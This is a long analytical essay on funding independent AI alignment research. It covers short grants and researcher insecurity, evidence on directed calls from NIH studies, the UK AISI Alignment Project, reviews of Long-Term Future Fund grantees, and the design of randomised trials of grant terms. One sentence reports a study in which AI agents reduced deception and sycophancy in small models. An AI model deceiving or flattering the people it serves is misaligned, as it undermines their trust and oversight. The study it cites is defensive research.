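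All of this is testimony, and much of it concerns the LTFF, which no longer exists. People who never applied because of the insecurity have written almost nothing about it. *Uncommon career advice* reports that at least one person who got in touch had drafted an account but didn't feel comfortable publishing it, which is understandable when a few funders decide most applications. Researchers whose renewals went smoothly also have little reason to write about them, so the published accounts could make the path look better or worse than it is.

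In one survey of people working on AI safety, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of strains such as burnout and worry. In a survey of early-career academics, 51% had considered leaving over work-related mental health. Both groups include people with steady salaries, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the strain comes from short grants.

### The case for letting people go

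A six-month grant is a cheap way for a funder to find out whether somebody is good at alignment research, if six months is long enough to tell. Suppose one newcomer in five turns out to be very good, and a six-month grant costs $36,000. Funding five newcomers for six months and the best of them for another eighteen costs $288,000, while funding all five for two years costs $720,000. The difference would pay for twelve more six-month grants.

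Leaving can also be the right outcome. Moehn found a software job that he considered high-impact. He had always enjoyed programming more than research, which left him doubting whether his work was useful. People who leave can also return. One person who replied to Moehn had given up on alignment in the mid-2000s, built a career as an engineer and returned in 2017 with more confidence and something to contribute. Another thought most people would do about as much good by working as a machine-learning engineer elsewhere for a year or two before joining a safety team.

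Pressure can also improve work. Moehn got his wasted hours under control just as his money ran out, which is what Manso's model would predict for someone mainly tempted to do too little. But Wang and colleagues, whose results are the most favourable to hardship, warn funders not to deliberately put obstacles in front of young scientists, because only those who stay in science can benefit.

These are good reasons for a funder to keep the right to stop paying, but not for leaving people to guess when it will stop or giving them no time to find something else. An alignment funder could offer a smaller version of the wind-down money that HHMI gives to investigators it drops. Suppose the funder pays $6,000 a month, declines to renew half of its six-month grants, and gives those people two extra months. This would add an average of $6,000, or about 17%, to each grant. Researchers could then spend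 the fifth month on their project and put off looking for a job until they knew they needed one.

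## Who sets the direction: applicants or funders

A funder who wants more work on a neglected question can offer money for research on it. This changes the direction of research but doesn't necessarily lead researchers to take more risks. A researcher who responds to a call for work on deception in language models may propose the safest project that fits, such as a slightly larger version of an existing test. A funder can also encourage risk without changing direction, by paying researchers to try projects in their own subject that will probably fail.

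Risk-taking and direction are connected because moving into a new subject is risky for the researcher. NIH-funded scientists who changed topic were less likely to have their grants renewed, even when they had proposed the change and the NIH had funded it.

Who chooses the research subject depends on how people get to apply. Applicants choose it when applications are open. In a directed call, the funder announces a subject and invites proposals on it. Some funders instead ask experts to nominate people, so the subject depends on whom the experts know and admire.

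### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The best evidence on directed calls comes from the NIH. Scientists usually send it their own ideas, but it also issues requests for applications, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses several hundred of these requests from the 2000s to estimate how much money it takes to draw scientists away from their usual work.

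Myers first measured how far each request was from each scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that compares the topics in two texts:

similarity = sum, over all topics, of (weight in text A × weight in text B)

A topic's weight rises with how often it appears in the text and falls with the square root of how common it is in the literature. Other things being equal, sharing a topic that appears in one paper in 10,000 therefore counts 100 times as much as sharing one that appears in one in 100.

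Myers then looked at who applied. In the model, scientists weigh the money they can expect, given the amount on offer and the number of likely rivals, against the burden of applying, which is greater for an unfamiliar subject. If they are equally likely to enter a competition close to their own subject and a more distant one with four times the expected money, the added burden of the distant one must be equivalent to about the difference in money.

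Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* finds that scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to move one standard deviation further from their past work. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the increase at $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. In an example from the paper's appendix, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would need the fourfold increase to work next on a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus instead of one against dengue, in the same species. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that scientists would want about $4 million in expected funding before changing their research by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides.

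Scientists find it hard to change research direction partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000. The other barriers are their specialised knowledge and their preferences about what they study.

Myers also measured the effect of the money by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the request. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, puts the increase found in the working paper at 16% to 24%, with no improvement in journal quality. Both effects faded after four to five years, and many scientists went back to their old subjects.

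The published paper gives a more favorable view of directed calls than these numbers do. Myers found that more productive scientists applied to them, which may more than offset the cost of switching. A funder can benefit from this selection effect without changing anyone's direction for long.

The estimates are based on scientists' decisions to apply, and the requests were not randomly assigned. NIH staff told Myers that they wrote requests to fill "portfolio gaps", subjects on which the agency had no active grants. Scientists may have been avoiding some of those subjects for reasons other than distance from their earlier work, which could make the estimated cost of switching too high.

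### What a small funder can take from this

The LTFF's average grant was about $43,000. Quadrupling that to attract someone to a different subject would cost $172,000, and the funder could support only a quarter as many people. Alignment researchers would probably switch for less, because theorists have no laboratory to re-equip and beginners have less specialised knowledge to abandon. Logan Smith changed direction twice on ordinary stipends, but he chose the new directions himself, which is different from being paid to take up a subject the funder prefers.

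A funder can also raise an applicant's expected payout without raising the grant, by improving the odds of winning. A $50,000 grant is worth $10,000 on average to an applicant with a 20% chance of winning, and $40,000 to one with an 80% chance. Inviting a few suitable people to apply might attract them about as well as a much larger open prize. Dinerstein reports that, in Myers's data, one extra competitor deterred scientists about as much as an $80,000 cut in funding. However, the funder has to know the suitable people already.

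Funders may spend less if they reach people before they specialise, but changing field early has drawbacks. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines people who applied for a PhD in a new discipline. They were less likely to get in, though a recommendation from someone who published in that discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to do exceptional work. A funder hoping that outsiders will transform alignment should expect many of them to struggle, and should probably pair them with someone who knows the field.

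Myers points out that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change subjects. Funders pay for results, so the money for months of learning has to come from elsewhere. The LTFF was a small exception, making grants such as $30,000 for eighteen months of study and research on corrigibility.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI's Alignment Project is the clearest example of a directed call in alignment. It opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. By 20 February 2026, when the institute announced the first 60 grants, the total had reached £27 million. That is an average of £450,000 per grant, roughly fourteen times the LTFF's average. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy had put around $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in a year before the launch, so the initial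 £15 million (about $20 million) was a large sum for so narrow a purpose.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven areas, which the institute chose because it thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates" them. Several are established academic subjects: cryptography and information theory, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probability, learning theory and cognitive science. The others, including interpretability, benchmarks, post-training methods and AI control, are closer to existing alignment work. Interpretability is harder to call underrated, since the LTFF and MATS had both been trying to reduce its share the year before.

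The institute organized its questions by discipline so that newcomers can read only the part in their own field. This probably makes it easier to switch into alignment research, because people can apply a familiar method to a new problem. For instance, Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT won a grant to study AI systems using the economics of rules, incentives and information, which they already work on.

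UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101 of the 800 or more short expressions of interest, judging them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. Under the rules in the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks to improve the proposal with a research sponsor from the institute. The sponsor gives an outsider the kind of contact in the field that helped the PhD applicants, before the final decision is made.

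Applicants can propose work outside the topic list. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* invites any project that would stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or produce systems that don't attempt them. But a small group of expert advisers guides the research focus. One of them, the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, supports the project because it seeks provable guarantees, which many experimental researchers would not put first.

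The grants may be too short to keep outsiders in the field. The institute recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, but the NIH requests in Myers's study typically paid for about four years and still had no lasting effect. Another round of grants could have kept some of these outsiders, and in February the institute said applications would open in the summer. UK AISI later told researchers in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant schemes.

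### Who can answer a directed call

According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), applicants to the Alignment Project must be affiliated with a university, research body, nonprofit or company. An independent researcher could presumably qualify through a charity that agreed to act as host. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund has a similar rule and normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones, which would be hard for someone living on the grant.

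In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says its £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project supports independent research and does not influence which projects win funding. It argues that outside teams should explore ideas that may not fit any one organisation's plans, partly because today's dominant methods may stop working. This is a good argument for funding exploratory work outside the companies, but it equally supports funding people who belong to no organisation, and they can't apply to the project on their own.

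The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in 2023, called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, tests of AI agents and synthetic content. It received over 100 proposals and gave more than $5 million to 11 of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists only organisations as recipients. The Forum, an industry body that now manages the fund, plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

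Coefficient Giving has also used directed calls. In February 2025 it opened one for technical safety research with about $40 million and a list of 21 research areas.

Smaller funders can be just as specific. The Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* covers four areas, including security technology and interactions among several AI systems. The institute accepts no proposals outside these areas, and it sets a much higher bar for proposals within them that don't match the work it has described.

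FAR.AI relies on nominations, mainly because it had too few people to evaluate open applications for the $12 million it received from Open Philanthropy. Its page *Grantmaking* says it planned to add public calls. Nomination spares most people a wasted application, and an expert may spot someone who would never have applied. But an unknown researcher with an unusual idea is the least likely to have an expert's support, and FAR.AI's nominators must have a strong record themselves.

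None of the 75 grants, 60 from the Alignment Project, 11 from the AI Safety Fund and four listed by FAR.AI, went to a person without an institution. The Alignment Project's rules exclude such people. For the other two schemes, the result may reflect who applied or whom the nominators knew.

### When to name the subject

A former NIH official defends directed calls in *I Wrote Research Funding Announcements for NIH for 22 Years* (2026). The official argues that scientists could always propose something else, and that directed calls let staff fund problems that needed attention instead of waiting for proposals on them. Thomas Insel, as director of the National Institute of Mental Health, also wanted directed calls for risky science that might do badly in ordinary review. A directed call can therefore protect bold projects if the people running it choose them, although Myers measured only changes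 of subject, not risk-taking.

The official counted just 14 such announcements from January to mid-March 2026. NIH (2026) now publishes a list of more than 30 "Highlighted Topics" and encourages scientists to apply through its broad calls. Myers's results suggest that a list like this will mostly attract people who already work on those subjects.

The Transformative AI Fund's staff argue for open applications on the grounds that funders can't request ideas they haven't had. The UK institute partly accepts this argument, since it is willing to look outside its own list. Naming a subject works best when the funder can describe a problem clearly and people in other fields already have the tools to work on it, as economists do with incentives. It is much less useful when the main difficulty is describing the problem better, which is how John Wentworth sees much of alignment.

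Nobody has compared the results of alignment research directed by applicants with those of research directed by funders. Who sets the direction matters less for newcomers in fellowships, whose mentors often choose their topics.

### Does a growing field drift toward what is easy to judge?

Wentworth also worries about what he calls the median researcher problem, in which the ideas that spread through a field are those its typical member finds convincing, even if its best members know better. He argues that psychology celebrated many findings that later failed to replicate because its typical researcher could not recognise badly designed studies, though its best researchers could.

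Wentworth expects that if a government suddenly spent $100 billion on alignment, people with only loosely relevant projects would soon make up more than 90% of the field. They would train newcomers and advise politicians, who can't judge the work and so rely on whoever seems expert. Good research might still get funded, but other researchers would struggle to find it. Wentworth compares this to the folk tale of a farmer who ties a ribbon round the tree where a leprechaun's gold is buried, and comes back to find a ribbon on every tree in the forest.

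Wentworth thinks alignment is especially vulnerable because it has nothing like a clinical trial to show which ideas work. He also thinks developers will notice and fix the easily measured failures anyway. He would rather have no public money than a large amount of it, partly because he fears it would speed up AI development itself. Apart from that fear, he is unsure whether the money would do harm, but he expects it to achieve less than a tenth of what its size would suggest.

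Other researchers have answered that:

- The trouble comes from the size of a field and the difficulty of its questions, so private money would cause it too.
- Private grantmakers in AI safety often rely on superficial signs of quality themselves.
- Machine learning is huge and gets a lot of public money, yet it still makes progress.
- France has many permanent, publicly funded research posts and has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the leading prize in mathematics, against 15 for the much larger United States.

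The French example is a better argument for secure jobs than a reply to Wentworth. Mathematicians can check a proof, but a correct theorem about alignment may have nothing to do with real AI systems. The machine learning example is weak for a similar reason, since researchers there can usually measure whether a method works. The first reply is stronger because Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety and security is growing several-fold in two years, and if rapid growth favours work that is easy to judge, rapid growth in private funding should too.

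The Alignment Project is partial evidence against Wentworth's view of public money. Specialists at a government institute wrote its agenda and made theory a large part of it, although theory is hard to judge. But they also scored proposals for feasibility and actionability, and both criteria favour work with a clear result.

AI systems have started to do well as researchers on measurable problems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already defined the failures, so the agents did not have to decide what was worth studying. AI models have done much worse at choosing the better of two safety research proposals.

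## What alignment's own record shows and what a trial would need

Almost all the good evidence on grant terms comes from university scientists, most of them American biomedical researchers who draw a salary, run a laboratory and apply to a large government agency. Independent alignment researchers usually do none of these things. Five differences between the two groups look big enough to change the results, though not all in the same direction.

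### How far the biomedical results carry over

The lack of a salary probably matters most. Independent researchers pay their rent from grants, so grant length should affect their behaviour more than it did among the professors Myers and Tham surveyed.

Alignment research has low equipment costs, so ideas are quicker to test and subjects cheaper to change than in biomedicine, which weakens the case for long grants. The exception is computing, which is a growing expense. Zhang and colleagues report that in November 2023 the LTFF gave Scott Viteri $10,000 for a year's computing to develop a new way of training language models. MATS now lets its technical fellows spend more than that in a month. Rented processors can run experiments on any subject, so a researcher who changes direction doesn't write off an investment as a biologist might. But a researcher who can't afford them will choose questions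 that don't need them, and a longer stipend won't change that.

Alignment funders also tend to know their applicants. Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* describes how Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Jesse Hoogland at MATS, became the main early backer of Hoogland's new research agenda through Manifund in 2023. A funder who knows a researcher this well can tell a good attempt that failed from a year of idleness, and can tolerate failure without a written promise to do so. But a researcher whom all the funders know can't turn to one who hasn't heard about a failure. A former LTFF manager wrote in a comment on *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that they had become sceptical of moving money "primarily within existing social circles". Compared with biomedicine, written terms probably matter less to people inside those circles and more to strangers, who have nothing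 else to rely on.

Much independent alignment research appears on LessWrong, where researchers can publish negative results without waiting for peer review. That should make exploration safer than in biomedicine, at least for researchers whose next funder reads the forum. Nicky Pochinkov planned to publish a year of LTFF-funded research there. Bilal Chughtai's stated goal was a conference paper, and researchers with that goal face much the same pressure as academics.

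Many alignment researchers also expect very capable AI within years rather than decades, which discourages slow projects whatever a funder offers. In the example based on Manso's model, an idea with a 30% chance of working at the first attempt was worth trying over five guaranteed periods but not over two. Someone who thinks only two useful periods remain will turn it down even with a five-year grant.

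The belief that powerful AI may come soon can also change a researcher's direction. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a team that had been writing software to check the designs of drug trials. When OpenAI released GPT-4, the team concluded that powerful AI might come sooner than it had thought, and it switched to AI safety because of this rather than its grant terms.

### What became of the LTFF's grantees

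Researchers could answer some of these questions from the LTFF's nine years of grants if anyone had systematically followed up the grantees. The closest thing to an audit is Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, from 2021. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for information about each grant from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, then sorted the grants by how they had turned out.

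| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere left out five more grants, worth $195,000 in total, because of possible conflicts of interest. Of the 23 grants evaluated, eleven (48%) did at least as well as expected. If all six untraceable grants had also met expectations, the figure would be 74%. Those six were also larger, averaging $48,000 against $30,000 for the rest. Sempere followed up on some of the grants that seemed to have produced nothing and found that a few had led to work that was unpublished or hard to find.

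Sempere was disappointed at first, then wondered whether the result meant that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. A success rate can't settle that, because a fund that backed long shots and a fund that chose badly among safe projects could both produce this table.

Grantees who had already done similar work did significantly better. Sempere suggests that people could first pursue a direction unpaid and get funding once they have shown they can do it, but admits that this has drawbacks. It would exclude anyone without savings. The two cases that Sempere published in detail were a series of videos about alignment and a community centre in Moscow, neither of them research. Sempere kept the others private, partly to spare people who had taken a risk and had nothing to show for it, so nobody else can check the judgements or re-sort the grants by a different question.

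The LTFF's own account of the year to March 2024 is thinner on outcomes. Zhang and colleagues discuss seven of the 141 grants at length and list outcomes for three:

- Gabriel Mukobi, who got $40,680 towards a master's degree, produced several publications, won places on four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and finished early enough not to need all the money.
- Joshua Clymer published the benchmark on instruction-following.
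- Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, who got $40,000 to turn finished forum posts into academic papers, had posted two preprints but had not yet published either formally.

The fund chose which grants to highlight. Another 38 grantees had asked for anonymity or no public report, so outsiders would struggle to follow about a quarter of the grants.

Even the best-known success is disputed. A senior figure in technical AI safety told the fund that Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders was much more valuable than the independent researchers' version, released at about the same time, because only Anthropic had produced enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang, who wrote the account, found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to judge.

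### Newer reviews

Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reviews six early successes and argues that a few of them can prove the value of the whole programme. Its main example is a 2023 grant of $143,000 to Hoogland's group, Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, the organisation that won the $160 million award. Manifund treats the grant as an equity stake and values it at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has regranted in total. But this valuation reflects how much a later funder liked the organisation, rather than what the research was worth. Richardson had already written that Timaeus would probably have found other funding some months later anyway.

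Richardson's review is more useful because it also covers three grants that seemed a poor fit for the programme. The complaints are that the sums were large, the recipients already had other funders, or the grantor was leading the project. None of the three is an example of failed research, but Richardson gives the clearest test of exploratory work in any of these reviews. The Timaeus grant would succeed if it showed whether a new agenda was viable, even if it produced no important results. Richardson judged that it had shown the agenda was viable.

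Outside evaluators have mostly looked at how the LTFF chose its grants. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, based on roughly ten researcher-days of work, recommends the fund for its strong applicants and sound basic selection process, but asks it to record its reasoning better. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says this evaluation can't be a guide to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope. *Review of Past Grants*, by an outsider who looked up old grants out of curiosity, criticizes EA Funds for publishing payout reports but little about results. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the new fund, including an assessment of its impact, with the first due before the end of 2026.

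None of these reviews compares funded applicants with unfunded ones or measures exploration. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* (2026) estimates how projects would fare at several levels of funding, including none, but these estimates are automated predictions. They mainly predict whether governments, companies or other outsiders will take up the work, which favours projects with an obvious user.

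### Measuring a change of direction

Novelty measures based on pairs of cited journals, like the one in the Japanese study, work poorly for alignment research because its papers often cite preprints and forum posts, which are not published in journals.

Keywords are no better, because the field has no agreed vocabulary. In October 2023 the LTFF paid Hoagy Cunningham for a "sparse coding project" and Logan Smith to pursue sparse autoencoders. They were working on the same thing, but a program that counted keywords could have recorded two subjects. It could just as easily have counted different subjects as one, since about a dozen grants in the same list mention "mechanistic interpretability" and cover quite different questions.

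Citations build up slowly, and in a small field a few people can determine the count. FutureSearch repeatedly notes that companies and governments rarely credit outside safety work in formal documents, even when they use it.

Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* that a project's riskiness is subjective, so somebody has to read the applications and classify them. This is practical in alignment, where a paragraph can describe most six-month projects. Without seeing names or grant lengths, two readers could compare a person's successive grants and decide whether the question changed, only the method changed, or neither did.

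The LTFF's list shows how this would work. In October 2023 the fund paid Thomas Kwa $14,880 for a study of what goes wrong when a system optimises an imperfect measure of a goal. Two months later it gave Kwa $75,000 for work on interpretability and control, a new question. Chughtai's two stipends, in August and October 2023, were for interpretability work under different supervisors, which most readers would probably call the same question. Grant dates also don't always show when the research was done, since Kwa's first grant paid for completed work.

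A change of question isn't always exploration. Moehn kept changing projects to impress possible employers, and some grantees will switch because their funder has lost interest in the subject. It would also help to count the lines of work that people tried, dropped and wrote up. One Astral Codex Ten grantee found that a neuroscience project would need more money than the programme could provide, moved to something else and returned the grant. A funder could ask every grantee what they had abandoned and why, and count the answers that would save someone else from repeating the attempt. It should keep this count out of renewal decisions, because otherwise people will start to invent abandoned projects.

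Neither count measures risk itself, so before the work starts, the funder could also ask the grantee and one reviewer how likely the main idea is to succeed.

### How many people a trial needs

The simplest useful trial would isolate the effect of grant length. A funder would choose its grantees as usual, then randomly assign each one six or twelve months of funding at the same monthly rate. Two years after the start, the readers would judge whether each person had changed research direction.

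The number of people needed depends on how often grantees change direction anyway. Of the first 24 projects in Astral Codex Ten's updates, about five had clearly changed course or stopped, so 20% is a reasonable guess, although few of them were about alignment. If longer grants raised the share to 30%, the usual formula gives:

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

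Here p₁ is the share who change direction on short grants and p₂ the share on long ones. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). With shares of 0.2 and 0.3, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 people in each arm and 580 in all. The LTFF made 327 grants in its busiest sixteen months. At that rate, it would have needed about two years and four months to reach 580.

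| Share changing direction on long grants, against 20% on short ones | People in all | Time at the LTFF's fastest pace |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 5,880 | 24 years |
| 25% | 2,180 | 9 years |
| 30% | 580 | 2 years 4 months |
| 40% | 158 | 8 months |

The top row uses the three-point difference that Myers and Tham found among tenured professors when they doubled a grant's length. No trial in this field could detect an effect that small among alignment researchers.

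Even 580 participants would be hard to find, because MATS put the whole technical field at about 500 people in the winter of 2023–24, and each person can enter the trial only once. The LTFF's pace of grantmaking overstates how quickly a trial could enrol researchers, because its grants included $500 for a laptop and $5,000 for meetups in Atlanta. Six of those 24 Astral Codex Ten grantees had sent no update. If a quarter of a trial's participants also failed to report, the funder would have to enrol about 770 to end up with 580.

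At $6,000 a month, 580 grants would cost about $31 million, nearly as much as the LTFF gave away in nine years. But most of that money would pay for research the funder wanted anyway. Stafford and colleagues estimate that running a trial of this general kind would cost perhaps £1 million, not counting the grants.

The same trial could also test the effect of tolerating failure. The funder would again draw lots, this time to choose half of each group, and promise them that a failed project won't count against renewal. The promise would cost almost nothing, and all 580 people would count towards both comparisons. The trial would be much worse at showing whether the promise matters more on short grants than on long ones, because detecting that difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect of the promise itself.

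Stafford and colleagues also stress deciding beforehand how to treat events that interrupt the comparison, such as a change of career or money from another source. Both are common in alignment. Zhang believes that Anthropic hired some of the independent researchers whom the LTFF had funded to work on sparse autoencoders. Leaving such people out of a trial could badly distort its results if short grants made them more likely to leave independent research, so it is safer to count everyone in the group they were assigned to.

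### Pooling funders and drawing lots

Stafford and colleagues estimated what a trial of partial lotteries in a British health research programme would require. To detect a moderate improvement in patient benefit, it would need 264 funded studies out of 1,320 applications. A funder that could enter 180 applications a year would take 7.3 years to allocate the grants, and the final results would arrive in about year 17. They conclude that funders should work together and prefer outcomes that appear early. An alignment trial has an advantage here, since readers can see a change in research question within two years.

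Funders could also save time by measuring something that every applicant supplies. The LTFF received 878 applications in the year to March 2023. A funder could ask all its applicants for two short plans, one for six months and one for twelve, and tell them that a lottery would decide which plan it funds. It would then have hundreds of pairs to compare. The plans would show only what applicants intend to do, but someone who may have to carry out either one has less reason to exaggerate than a professor imagining a windfall.

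Merle Jacob, who reviewed the article, objected that real cases with several cooperating funders are rare. Alignment now has one in *Lightcone Commons*, which already brings several funders and their applications together. If a tenth of the roughly $20 million expected in its first round went to trial stipends averaging $54,000, the round would add about 37 people. With quarterly rounds of that size, the trial would take four years to fill. Using a quarter of the money instead would fill it in just over a year and a half. The funders keep full control of their grants, so each would have to agree to accept the draw.

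A shared platform would also help with a problem that a single funder can't control. Someone assigned a six-month grant may get another six months of funding elsewhere, which would make the two groups more alike. If 30% of the short-grant group did this and then behaved like the long-grant group, the comparison would be between rates of 23% and 30%, and the trial would need about 1,240 people.

Drawing lots among proposals near the cut-off would instead show what the money does for people who might otherwise get nothing. There are enough borderline cases to make this fair. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, published a disguised list of grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. But the numbers are small, as they were in New Zealand's lottery. If UK AISI had drawn lots among the 40 shortlisted Alignment Project proposals nearest the cut-off, it would have had 20 in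 each group, enough to reliably detect a rise in an outcome's rate from 20% to 60%, but not a much smaller one.

Small trials might still be worth running. *Research funder's handbook*, by Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, encourages funders to start small, as long as they decide beforehand how they will learn from the result. Stafford and colleagues fear that another five years of small pilots won't add up to convincing evidence. Both can be right. If several funders agreed on the same two grant lengths and the same rule for counting a change of direction, each could run a trial within its budget and they could combine the results later.

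The strongest objection to a trial is that it would take too long. EA Funds cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will largely determine whether the field grows big enough to use the money coming to it. Someone who believes this won't wait until 2029 for a trial's results. It would be quicker to use the EA Funds database, which already lists the LTFF's public grants. Two readers could record whether each person who appears in it more than once changed their research question. They couldn't separate the effect of the grant terms from the effect of who was chosen, but they could replace the guess of 20% with a measured figure in a few weeks.
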